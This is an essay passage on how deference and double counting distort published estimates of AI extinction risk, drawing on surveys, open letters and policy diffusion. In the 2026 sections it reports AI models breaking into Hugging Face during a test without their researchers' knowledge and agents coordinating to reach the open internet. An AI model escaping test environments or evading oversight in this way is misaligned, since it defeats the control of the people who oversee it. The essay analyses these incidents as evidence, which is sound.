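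Garfinkel said that he had picked unflattering examples and that a full review would look better. Yudkowsky was also only about twenty when he made the earliest forecast. The list shows that his confidence has sometimes been misplaced, but not how accurate he is overall. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

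Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records mostly never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still take his general outlook seriously. In one of Ngo's examples, Yudkowsky gives a claim a 90% probability and everyone else gives it 10%. A reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and then give it 30% of the weight. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%, which is still about twice everyone else's estimate despite the heavy discount.

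Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. The strength of this evidence depends on why they moved. Their agreement is a reason to take Yudkowsky more seriously if they checked his arguments or saw events support his views, but if they moved because they trusted him, citing their agreement as a reason to trust him counts his opinion twice. Neither side had data that could distinguish between these explanations.

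### Arguments that reach people through a filter

Members of both communities often say that they respond to arguments and not to the people who make them. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's post, doubts that the two are so easy to separate. If someone you respect gives technical reasons for their estimate of when AI will arrive, you may think the reasons convinced you when you were really looking for permission to agree.

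Selection also affects which arguments a newcomer hears. Emrik compares this with the philosophy of religion, where about 70% of specialists accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all the philosophers in the same survey. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who already believe in God are more likely to choose the subject.

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere made a similar complaint about the arguments themselves. He said that a small, intelligent community had spent years looking for reasons to fear AI, and that no comparable community had put as much effort into looking for reasons not to. Suppose equally good arguments exist on both sides, but a hundred people are looking for reasons to worry and only five for reasons not to. A newcomer who deferred to nobody and judged every argument she came across fairly would still end up too worried. The gap in effort has probably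 narrowed since AI became a major political issue, because companies and politicians who oppose regulation now have strong reason to pay for counter-arguments.

Some members may also react against outsiders. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who commented on Clarke's post, calls this "anti-deference". If the AI critic Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce general intelligence, people who don't respect him might become more confident that it is coming soon. In DeGroot's terms, they are giving his opinion a negative weight, which moves them in the wrong direction if his opinion contains any information.

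Averaging can't improve estimates that were based on little evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad has written a long series on how effective altruists form their beliefs, covering deference, peer review and how much evidence they demand for extraordinary claims. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) he criticises a habit he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. Someone makes a dramatic claim about the future, and a critic objects that there is little evidence for it. The defender offers no further evidence, but replies that even a 1% chance of it being true would make it matter enormously.

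Thorstad points out that anyone can invent dramatic claims, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that claim a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who assigns 1% to one of them has to explain why.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad quotes as an example, answered that reasonable people disagree about which claims start out implausible, so Thorstad can't assume that his own starting point is correct and that anyone who disagrees must argue against it. Chappell also thinks refusing to name a probability amounts to treating it as zero.

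Chappell is right that neither side can assume its starting point without argument, and there is far more evidence about AI than about carols. But Thorstad's objection does apply to lists of p(doom) figures. If B and C had never studied AI and wrote 2% because 0% seemed arrogant, a reader of the list couldn't tell their figures from ones based on a year's research.

### How "virtually 100%" became 99.99%

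Medical researchers can check whether a widely repeated claim has much evidence behind it by tracing citations. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations among 242 papers about whether a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in patients with a rare muscle disorder. He identified three distortions. Authors neglected papers that weakened the claim (citation bias), repeated it in papers that had no data on it (amplification), and cited hypotheses as facts (a form of invention).

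Other researchers have found similar patterns in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built around 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but a paper that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced chains of citations about food and water to the last document in each, then checked whether that document made the claim and whether it gave a source.

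The same method works on a much smaller scale for Yudkowsky's own estimate. In his April 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", he wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it from 0% to 0%. If he was rounding to whole percentages, he put the chance of survival below 0.25% and the risk above 99.75%, though he may have meant the line as rhetoric. In a June post, Garfinkel described this view as a "virtually 100%" chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. In a comment on that post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote, without giving a source, that Yudkowsky thinks the chance of doom is "something like 99.99%". An online bibliography entry for Garfinkel's post repeats the "virtually 100%" figure.

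The extra digits mattered to Shah's argument. He reasoned that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one world in 10,000, which makes work on pandemics 10,000 times less valuable. It would be 400 times less valuable at 99.75% and 100 times less valuable at 99%, though "virtually 100%" could describe all three percentages.

This distortion is mild compared with Greenberg's. Shah signalled that the number was approximate, and everyone in the chain correctly conveyed that Yudkowsky was close to certain. But someone who saw the figure in several places would still have seen only one person's estimate. Garfinkel and Shah both quoted it to disagree with it. Garfinkel put the risk this century in the low to middle single digits, and Shah put it below 50%.

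People can also repeat only part of a forecast. According to a summary of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert gives full automation of work a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Someone who remembers only the earlier date will think the experts expect full automation much sooner than they do.

### Why deferring can still be sensible

Nobody has time to study everything, and someone who never deferred to others would be wrong about most things. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, defended a strong form of epistemic modesty, arguing that you should treat your own judgment as one among many and give hardly any extra weight to an argument because you find it convincing. This is close to Elga's Equal Weight View, but applied to everyone as capable as you rather than just one adviser.

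Someone who followed Lewis's advice on deference would consider the views of everyone competent to judge AI risk, not only those of effective altruists. That group includes many people who have never visited either forum and think the danger is small.

The common reply that outsiders don't know the arguments isn't enough by itself to dismiss their disagreement. A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 shows that two people can't knowingly disagree if they start from the same probabilities, both reason perfectly, and both know all this about each other, know that the other knows it, and so on. This holds even if one has read much more, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. Mark Zuckerberg has surely read less about AI risk than Yudkowsky. But Zuckerberg remains unpersuaded even though he knows that Yudkowsky has studied it for decades, and that is evidence too. If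 we ignore it, we are assuming that Yudkowsky starts from better assumptions or reasons better, which is the point in dispute.

A better defence of trusting your own community depends on knowing how its members came to their views. Suppose half of all people start out giving some claim a 20% probability and half give it 30%. Someone then investigates. There is a 10% chance that her findings justify raising anyone's estimate by ten percentage points, a 10% chance that they justify lowering it by ten, and an 80% chance that she finds nothing useful. After investigating, she gives the claim a 30% probability.

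An outsider can't tell whether she started at 30% and found nothing or started at 20% and found something. The first is eight times as likely, so an outsider who began at 20% should move only to about 21%. A friend who also began at 20%, and remembers that she used to say 20%, knows that she found something and should move to 30%. If he remembers that she always said 30%, he should stay at 20%. In both cases the friend can disagree with the outsider without claiming to be cleverer.

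On this reasoning, the two communities' concern about AI deserves different amounts of weight. Yudkowsky already feared AI when he founded LessWrong, and many people joined because they liked his writing, so rationalists were unusually concerned from the start. Effective altruism grew largely out of work on global poverty, and many of its members turned to AI later. Karnofsky publicly criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but by 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. His change of mind is more informative than the opinion of someone who arrived already worried, if evidence changed his mind rather than years of conversation with worried colleagues. Readers can't tell which it was from a list of names, though people who know him well may be able to.

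Defenders also point out how much members disagree in public, which is some evidence against deference, but people can defer a lot and still disagree. Garfinkel put the risk at a few per cent while Yudkowsky was close to certain of doom, a gap that would be unlikely if everyone copied the leader. But suppose three people's impressions are 2%, 6% and 40%, and each gives half the weight to a leader who says 20%. They will report 11%, 13% and 30%, which still differ widely even though the leader's view has half the weight in each.

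### Reporting impressions and final beliefs separately

One remedy is for people to give two numbers: their independent impression and what they believe after considering other people's views. In the example at the beginning, A, B and C would publish impressions of 20%, 2% and 2%. Anyone could average these to get 8%, which all three could then adopt as their final belief. They would still benefit from one another's work, and nobody's opinion would count twice.

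The separation also protects people who think for themselves. Ngo worried that judging people by their track records rewards those who report cautious, averaged beliefs and punishes those who report what they personally concluded. Readers would then defer to people who were also deferring, and ignore people with original ideas. If everyone labelled which kind of belief their numbers expressed, readers could compare numbers of the same kind.

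Reporting an independent impression is hard because people can't easily remove from their thinking what they have absorbed from others. Suppose B and C try to report their impressions but a quarter of each figure still comes from A. They will say 6.5% instead of 2%, and the three figures will average 11%. That is closer to 8% than the original 14% was, but A still has half the weight in the average. And if all three formed their impressions from the same book, those impressions won't be statistically independent, however carefully they label the numbers.

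Clarke made the more modest request that people say whom they are deferring to and how. For example, someone might say that she put her own numbers into Cotra's forecasting model after half an hour's thought, or that she trusts Cotra because Cotra has thought about it most. Similarly, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Broad Timelines* gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five, and adds that deferring to other experts wouldn't make these timelines much longer.

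If people also report how much weight they gave each other's estimates, readers can correct for the double counting. If B's 11% is an even split between his own impression and A's 20%, his own impression was 2 × 11 − 20, or 2%. If C's 11% gives equal weight to C's own impression, A's 20% and B's 11%, C's own impression was 3 × 11 − 20 − 11, also 2%. Without the weights, the same reports of 20%, 11% and 11% could be three independent estimates, and their average of 14% would then need no correction. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give only a name and a percentage, so readers can't tell whether the estimates are independent.

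## Did AI researchers copy one another or respond to the same evidence?

Most researchers don't say whom they deferred to, so outsiders have to infer it from how opinions changed. This is hard because copying and reacting to the same news both shift opinions in the same direction at about the same time. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because someone who didn't understand mirrors couldn't tell whether a person was moving their reflection or the reflection was moving the person.

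Suppose the average researcher's estimate of AI risk rises by ten percentage points in a year. Write e for the rise that the year's news would have caused in someone working alone, and b for the weight that each researcher gives to the average change among colleagues. Then

average rise = e + b × average rise = e / (1 − b)

| Weight on colleagues (b) | Rise from the news alone (e) | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
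| 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 10 points |

Someone who sees only the total can't tell these cases apart, and surveying more people wouldn't help. In the last row, the news justified two points, and the other eight came from researchers reacting to one another. To tell the cases apart, an observer needs other information, such as what people say privately, when they changed their minds and why.

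| What to check | If researchers mostly copied | If researchers mostly responded to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | Calmer than public statements, if people copied to fit in | Rise along with public statements |
| Timing | Endorsements follow famous endorsements | Endorsements follow technical events |
| Growth in numbers | Slow at first, then faster as more people speak | A burst after each event, then slower |
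| Reasons | The same few, or trust in someone else | Varied, and tied to what people observed |
| Contrary evidence | Little change while prominent people stay worried | Estimates fall |

Each test has gaps. Asking researchers anonymously can reveal that some signed a letter to please their colleagues, but not that others sincerely adopted a colleague's opinion, because they would give the same answer in private.

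### What researchers say anonymously

Katja Grace has led four surveys of machine learning researchers for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and defends her methods in its *FAQ*. The group invites people who have published at leading conferences and publishes their answers anonymously. The invitations don't mention risk. The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

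| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

The 2016 survey asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. The later surveys asked both questions, and in 2022 and 2023 the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%.

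The median risk stayed at 5% across the middle two surveys, despite the events between them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) came out a few months before ChatGPT. By the next survey, researchers had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and many well-known people had signed the pause letter or the extinction statement.

But the respondents had noticed the technical progress. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2059 to 2047. So the typical researcher came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more worried about extinction.

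It therefore seems unlikely that the wave of public concern in 2023 came from a general rise in private concern, whether through copying or new evidence. A minority who were already worried may have started to say so, or a small number of people may have changed their minds a great deal, and either change might not show up in a median. The comparison is also imperfect because AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from two conferences and its 2023 one from six publication venues.

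The median's doubling to 10% by December 2024 may overstate how far private opinion followed public opinion, because the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer this kind of question with a round number, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Across all three versions of the extinction question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

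Private estimates therefore probably rose a little between the surveys, but the anonymous answers don't show why. In those 14 months OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize and used the attention to repeat his warnings. Either could have raised the estimates.

AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The answers were by then over 18 months old, so they weren't a reaction to that summer's news, though the timing might have made them look like one. They also can't show how much private concern grew in 2026.

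### How much wording and missing answers could explain

Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. One version asked only about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Such a catastrophe can't be more probable than one caused by AI advances of any kind, since the broader category includes it. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the change in wording shifted the median by as much as it shifted over the next 14 months.

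A 2023 study that Grace discusses found an even larger effect. Its organisers first gave people examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that AI Impacts' respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who hadn't. Her reply makes it unlikely that respondents who wrote 5% meant a minute probability, though it leaves open whether they can tell 5% from 1% on a question like this.

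Who answers matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event whose organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an evening about AI and extinction are also unlikely to resemble AI researchers in general.

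AI Impacts avoids most of this problem by writing to everyone on its publication lists, but nine in ten didn't answer in 2024. Suppose that 45% of the researchers invited would have put the risk at 10% or more. If 11% of them answered and 9% of the others did, each group would make up half of the respondents. That two-point difference in response rates would be enough to raise the median to about 10%.

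Grace has a good answer to this worry for the 2023 survey. The median was also 5% among people who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or very little thought, so the overall figure can't be due to researchers taking part because they were worried about AI. But someone who can't remember thinking about a subject has little private evidence about it, so her 5% is probably either a guess or a figure she picked up from others. The survey can accurately show what researchers think even if many of them have hardly thought about the question.

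One of Grace's findings is weak evidence against copying. If concern had spread mainly from the American and British communities where people first argued about AI risk, researchers who studied elsewhere should be less worried. In 2023, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia had higher median risk estimates than the others. The evidence is weak because many of them may have since moved to the United States.

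Surveys with other questions give very different impressions of the same profession. Portfolio cites a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Someone can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about what AI is doing now. By contrast, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, though a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

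### A hundred researchers in October 2026

Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. About 39% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 16% wanted to suspend it temporarily.

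In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a slower one. Less than two years later, Cybernews asked what should happen, and 55% supported slowing down. Because the questions differed, the higher figure doesn't establish that support rose. Playtech says that the Cybernews participants had published or contributed to work on AI, but not how Cybernews chose them or how many declined. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the unknown selection method could make the true error much larger.

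The respondents disagreed about the biggest danger of the next ten years, with 38% choosing misuse by people, 28% choosing effects on society such as concentrated power, and only 20% choosing AI that pursues the wrong goals. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. The Cybernews figures add up to the same result, so this is probably the same survey. If so, a reader who counted both articles would count the same 103 people twice.

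### What the pause-letter signers wanted

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They wrote their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), for a university course, and it has not been peer reviewed.

Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter and worried about political polarisation and convincing phishing emails. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons. Camilo Rojas, also at MIT, feared that people would become too attached to chatbots that act as personal coaches. Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots, objected that companies were releasing products they didn't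 understand, which nobody would tolerate on a railway. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried mostly about extinction, and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

If these people had simply copied one another's beliefs, they would probably have given more similar reasons. The interviews are therefore evidence against copying, at least among early signers. But because their reasons varied, the signers agree on much less than the letter suggests. They all thought AI was developing too fast, so they provide several partly separate lines of evidence for that claim. The interviews support counting only a few of them as endorsers of concern about extinction.

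Struckman and Kupiec trace nearly all of the signers' reasons to a single observation, that even the developers of large AI models don't understand how the models work. Vardi's concern about phishing emails and Koppel's about extinction both stem from it. If the observation turned out to matter less than people thought in 2023, many of the signers would have been wrong for the same reason.

A person can also form a belief independently and still sign because others have. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he signed because the famous names already on it gave it a chance of influencing the public.

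Three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and those who did were explaining a past decision, so someone who signed because a friend asked may sincerely remember a better reason. Still, the larger 2024 survey is consistent with their answers. Portfolio reports that 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

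Three estimates from the autumn of 2026 show how hard the test is to apply to numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Evan Hubinger at over 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. The three people clearly weren't repeating one figure, but their estimates differ in time frame and conditions, so the spread doesn't show how much they disagree.

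### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both say that AI improved much faster than they had expected. In a talk quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Bengio said that researchers had expected human-level AI in decades or centuries and now think it might take a few years. Hinton gave a further reason for concern in interviews in 2023. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost immediately, which human brains can't do. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind.

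Other people can check both reasons, and neither amounts to trusting a colleague, so the reasons test favours evidence over copying here. Bengio also signed the pause letter several weeks before Hinton left Google, so he wasn't following Hinton's public example, though the two have known each other for decades and may well have talked in private.

But Hinton and Bengio were responding to much of the same evidence. Both had watched language models improve, as had everyone else in the field. A reader who already knows how fast the models improved mainly learns from them how two very capable people interpret that progress. Others interpreted it differently. Between 2022 and 2023, the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys also came to expect powerful AI about 12 years sooner, but their estimate of the risk of extinction didn't change. Expecting AI sooner is a reason to think it more dangerous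 only if one also believes that people need the extra time to make it safe.

Hinton's recent figure may not be a separate estimate. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. His wording suggests he was commenting on someone else's number, perhaps Hubinger's, which had been in the news that week. If it was Hubinger's, a list that shows both men at about 10% contains one estimate and Hinton's opinion that it sounds reasonable.

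### The order of events in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out about a week later. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, linked the letter to a wider move from voluntary safety commitments towards formal rules.

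For the signers, this order fits a response to evidence better than it fits copying. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article describes the previous two years as a period in which people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument. There was no obvious new wave of famous endorsements for the employees to follow. But a letter with over a thousand names takes time to organise, so work on it may have begun before the disclosure. The letter is also mainly about automated AI research, so the breach may have encouraged people to sign something they already believed.

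The order of events in September is harder to interpret because researchers' statements followed both technical news and a colleague's dramatic resignation. By then other developers had disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI and METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had described how hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet, and OpenAI had released a new model, Astra. Then Coxon resigned. Within days, several colleagues made alarming statements and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

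Cases where only one of the two causes was present would help separate them. The closest is Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, which came months before the summer's incidents and drew far less attention than Coxon's post. Perhaps people needed the incidents to take such a warning seriously. But public anger about data centres, which Lichtenberg gives as the reason Coxon's post spread so widely, would explain the difference equally well.

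The spring of 2023 is no easier to interpret. The pause letter appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, Hinton left Google a month later, and the extinction statement followed at the end of May. Technical events and famous endorsements came so often that almost any signature followed soon after both, so timing doesn't clearly show which prompted it. The timing test therefore modestly favors shared evidence in July 2026 and is inconclusive for the other cases.

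### One breach and a thousand reactions

Even if the employees all responded sensibly to the breach, their reactions would give outsiders only one body of evidence, because all of them learned from the same event.

Suppose a thousand researchers each think there is a 10% chance that AI companies will lose control of an advanced system. They then learn of a breach that is three times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false. Each researcher's odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, so all of them correctly move to 25%. A reader who also started at 10% and has heard about the breach should move to 25% too. If she then counted just ten of the researchers' reactions as further independent evidence of the same strength, she would triple her odds ten more times and end up above 99.99%, even though only one breach had occurred.

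The researchers' reactions can still help her judge how important the breach was. On her own, she might have thought it only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would move her from 10% to about 14%. Seeing that knowledgeable people took it more seriously might persuade her to use 3 instead, which would bring her to 25%. More people with the same interpretation would then add nothing.

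A second incident, in which a different company's model broke out of a differently built test, would raise her probability to 50% when combined with the first, if it also had a Bayes factor of 3. The two incidents would be weaker evidence if they had the same cause, such as a common mistake in isolating test environments. She would therefore learn more from a list of incidents, with the model and cause of each, than from a list of people alarmed by them.

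Other companies reported incidents soon after OpenAI did, perhaps because OpenAI's report led them to search their own records. If so, the incidents may have been happening for some time, and the reports came close together because that was when the companies started looking.

### What the growth curve can and can't show

Copying and shared evidence can also make the number of endorsers grow differently over time. Suppose 1,000 researchers learn of one alarming event, and each month a fifth of those who haven't yet signed a letter about it do so. Then 200 sign in the first month, 160 in the second and 128 in the third, so growth is fastest at the start. If researchers instead sign only after hearing from someone who already has, growth starts slowly, speeds up until about half have signed, and then slows.

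In 2009, the economist Peyton Young worked out how to look for such differences when some people are easier to persuade than others. He distinguished between people who adopt an idea because they encounter it, because enough others have adopted it, and because they have seen it work for earlier adopters. The last reason barely applies to warnings about extinction, since nobody can yet see whether the earlier endorsers were right.

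A slow start followed by rapid growth in endorsements doesn't prove that researchers copied one another. If the evidence keeps getting stronger, with a minor incident one year and several serious ones the next, endorsements from researchers who never spoke to each other would follow much the same curve.

The counts available so far are too poor for even a rough test. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 names when it came out and about 1,400 by the autumn. That looks like a burst followed by slower growth, but the organisers collected the first thousand names before publication, and the order in which people signed isn't public. For the pause letter, Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, while the Future of Life Institute's counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026. A curve through these totals would fall, but 18,000 people are unlikely to have withdrawn. The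 institute may have removed unverified names or changed what it counts.

### People who saw the same models and weren't persuaded

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has watched the same models improve and remains unworried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, compared with 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. The list relies partly on Wikipedia and on figures collected by the campaign group PauseAI, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. LeCun has long argued that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence.

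LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio rules out the simplest version of copying, in which the whole field follows its most famous members. Researchers may still have copied within camps, since anyone who wanted to follow an eminent colleague could choose either side. No leader of Meta, where LeCun then worked, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Meta's staff may have been following LeCun, the company's interests, or their own judgment.

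LeCun's disagreement also shows that someone can understand the shared evidence without being worried by it. This counts less against the evidence than it might seem to, because people who respond to it equally strongly can end up far apart if they started with different estimates. Suppose an event has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of serious risk. Someone who began at 2% moves to about 17%, while someone who began at 0.01% moves to about 0.1%, which is still too low to lead them to sign a letter. To learn whether the evidence moved LeCun, we would need to know his earlier estimate as well as his present one.

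Other critics have different objections. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and predictions of extinction aren't. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could build a deadly virus, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a cleverer system could trick someone into doing the work. Xing and Larsen disagree about a particular step, which a biologist could examine without knowing how many people are on each side.

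Khlaaf's objection concerns the remaining test, which is whether people worry less when the evidence is reassuring. The reports on the Hugging Face breach, for example, also revealed gaps in OpenAI's test procedures. If the company closed those gaps and its next, more capable models stayed inside their test environments, people who had responded to the breach should become somewhat less worried, while people who had merely followed their colleagues would stay worried until their colleagues changed their minds. If people said that no result could reassure them, that would support Khlaaf's objection.

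Nobody seems to have recorded such changes systematically, and publicly stated estimates are a poor substitute. Hinton's went from 10–20% in the 2025 list to 10% in September 2026, an apparent fall during a year of alarming incidents. He may not have changed his mind, though, because the later estimate covers only the next decade and the earlier one gives no time frame. There is no basis yet for deciding either way.

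### Records that would separate the two

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of repeated answers from the same people. AI Impacts writes to a new set of authors each time, so its surveys can't show whether individual researchers became more worried or people who were already more worried joined the field. The surveys may also miss the people closest to the newest models. Portfolio notes that AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. A panel of researchers who gave private estimates every few months, with reasons, would have shown whose estimates changed after the breach in July 2026 and whose changed only after Coxon's post in September.

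Even a good panel would be of limited use in a month with both a breach and a famous resignation. An experiment could separate their effects. Organisers could randomly divide several hundred researchers who hadn't followed the news into four groups. The first would read a technical report on an incident, the second a list of well-known people worried about it, the third both, and the fourth neither. Everyone would then privately estimate the risk.

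If the report alone raised estimates by five points and the list alone by none, the researchers would be responding to evidence. If the list alone raised them by five points, that would be deference, and readers would have reason to give later signatures less weight. The most useful comparison might be between the group that read only the report and the group that read both. People who have just studied the evidence should need the list only to check their own reading, so a large difference between the two groups would mean that famous names still strongly influenced people who could judge the evidence for themselves.

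## Why governments endorse one another's statements on AI risk

Governments may endorse a statement on AI risk because they have examined the evidence, but they also sign to please an ally, to attract investors, or because everyone else at the meeting is signing. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Those signatures amount to 29 assessments only if each signatory examined the evidence for itself. The distinction matters because a government's warning can seem weightier than a researcher's, since governments have scientific advisers, intelligence agencies and the power to demand information from companies.

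### Four ways a policy spreads

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's policy choices affect another's. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) sets out four mechanisms that could explain why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread widely in the late twentieth century.

In learning, a government changes its beliefs because of what happened elsewhere. If growth speeds up in countries that privatise their industries, that is some evidence that privatisation works. In competition, a government matches a rival's lower taxes because it fears losing investors. Coercion ranges from loan conditions to a powerful country's ability to frame the discussion. In emulation, a government adopts a policy because its peers or respected experts consider it appropriate, even if it can't judge the results.

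| Mechanism | Why a government might sign a declaration on AI risk | What its signature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It studied another country's test results and found them alarming | A further assessment of the risk |
| Competition | It wants AI companies to open offices there | Nothing about the risk |
| Coercion | A powerful ally wants it to sign | Nothing beyond the ally's view |
| Emulation | Countries it sees as peers have signed | Nothing beyond the peers' views |

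Even when governments learn from one another, they may learn about something other than the risk. In most of Simmons and colleagues' examples, governments learn whether a policy works. A government might learn from Britain that hosting an AI safety summit brings good publicity, then host one itself without forming a view on whether AI is dangerous.

Learning may not lead governments to the truth either. Simmons and colleagues describe Chang Kil Lee and David Strang's study of rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded to evidence that a smaller public sector helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that a bigger one did.

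Emulation is easiest to see when a country signs something it can't carry out. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. The poorer governments may have been sincere. A country with no AI laboratory and nobody who can test a model is in a similar position when it promises to manage the risks of frontier AI.

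Governments may also sign for reasons other than imitation. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking policies in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence that the policies spread in four ways: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and gave way to state governments. The effect of imitation was shorter-lived than the other three.

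A reader who doesn't know which mechanism led a government to sign has to average over them. Suppose a fifth of governments assess AI risk themselves, and have a 90% chance of signing a declaration if the risk is serious and a 45% chance if it isn't. The rest have a 95% chance of signing either way. A randomly chosen government then has a 94% chance of signing if the risk is serious and an 85% chance if it isn't, so its signature has a Bayes factor of only 1.1. A signature from a government that did its own assessment has a factor of 2, so identifying those governments is more informative than counting the others.

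### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute. Some customs occurred together more often than chance would explain, and he took this as evidence of general laws of social development. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. If ten neighbouring peoples had all inherited the same combination of customs from a common ancestor, Tylor was counting one case as ten.

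Counting countries has the same problem. The EU signed the 2023 declaration alongside six of its own member states, which share much of their technology law and many of their advisers, so at least those seven signatures aren't separate observations.

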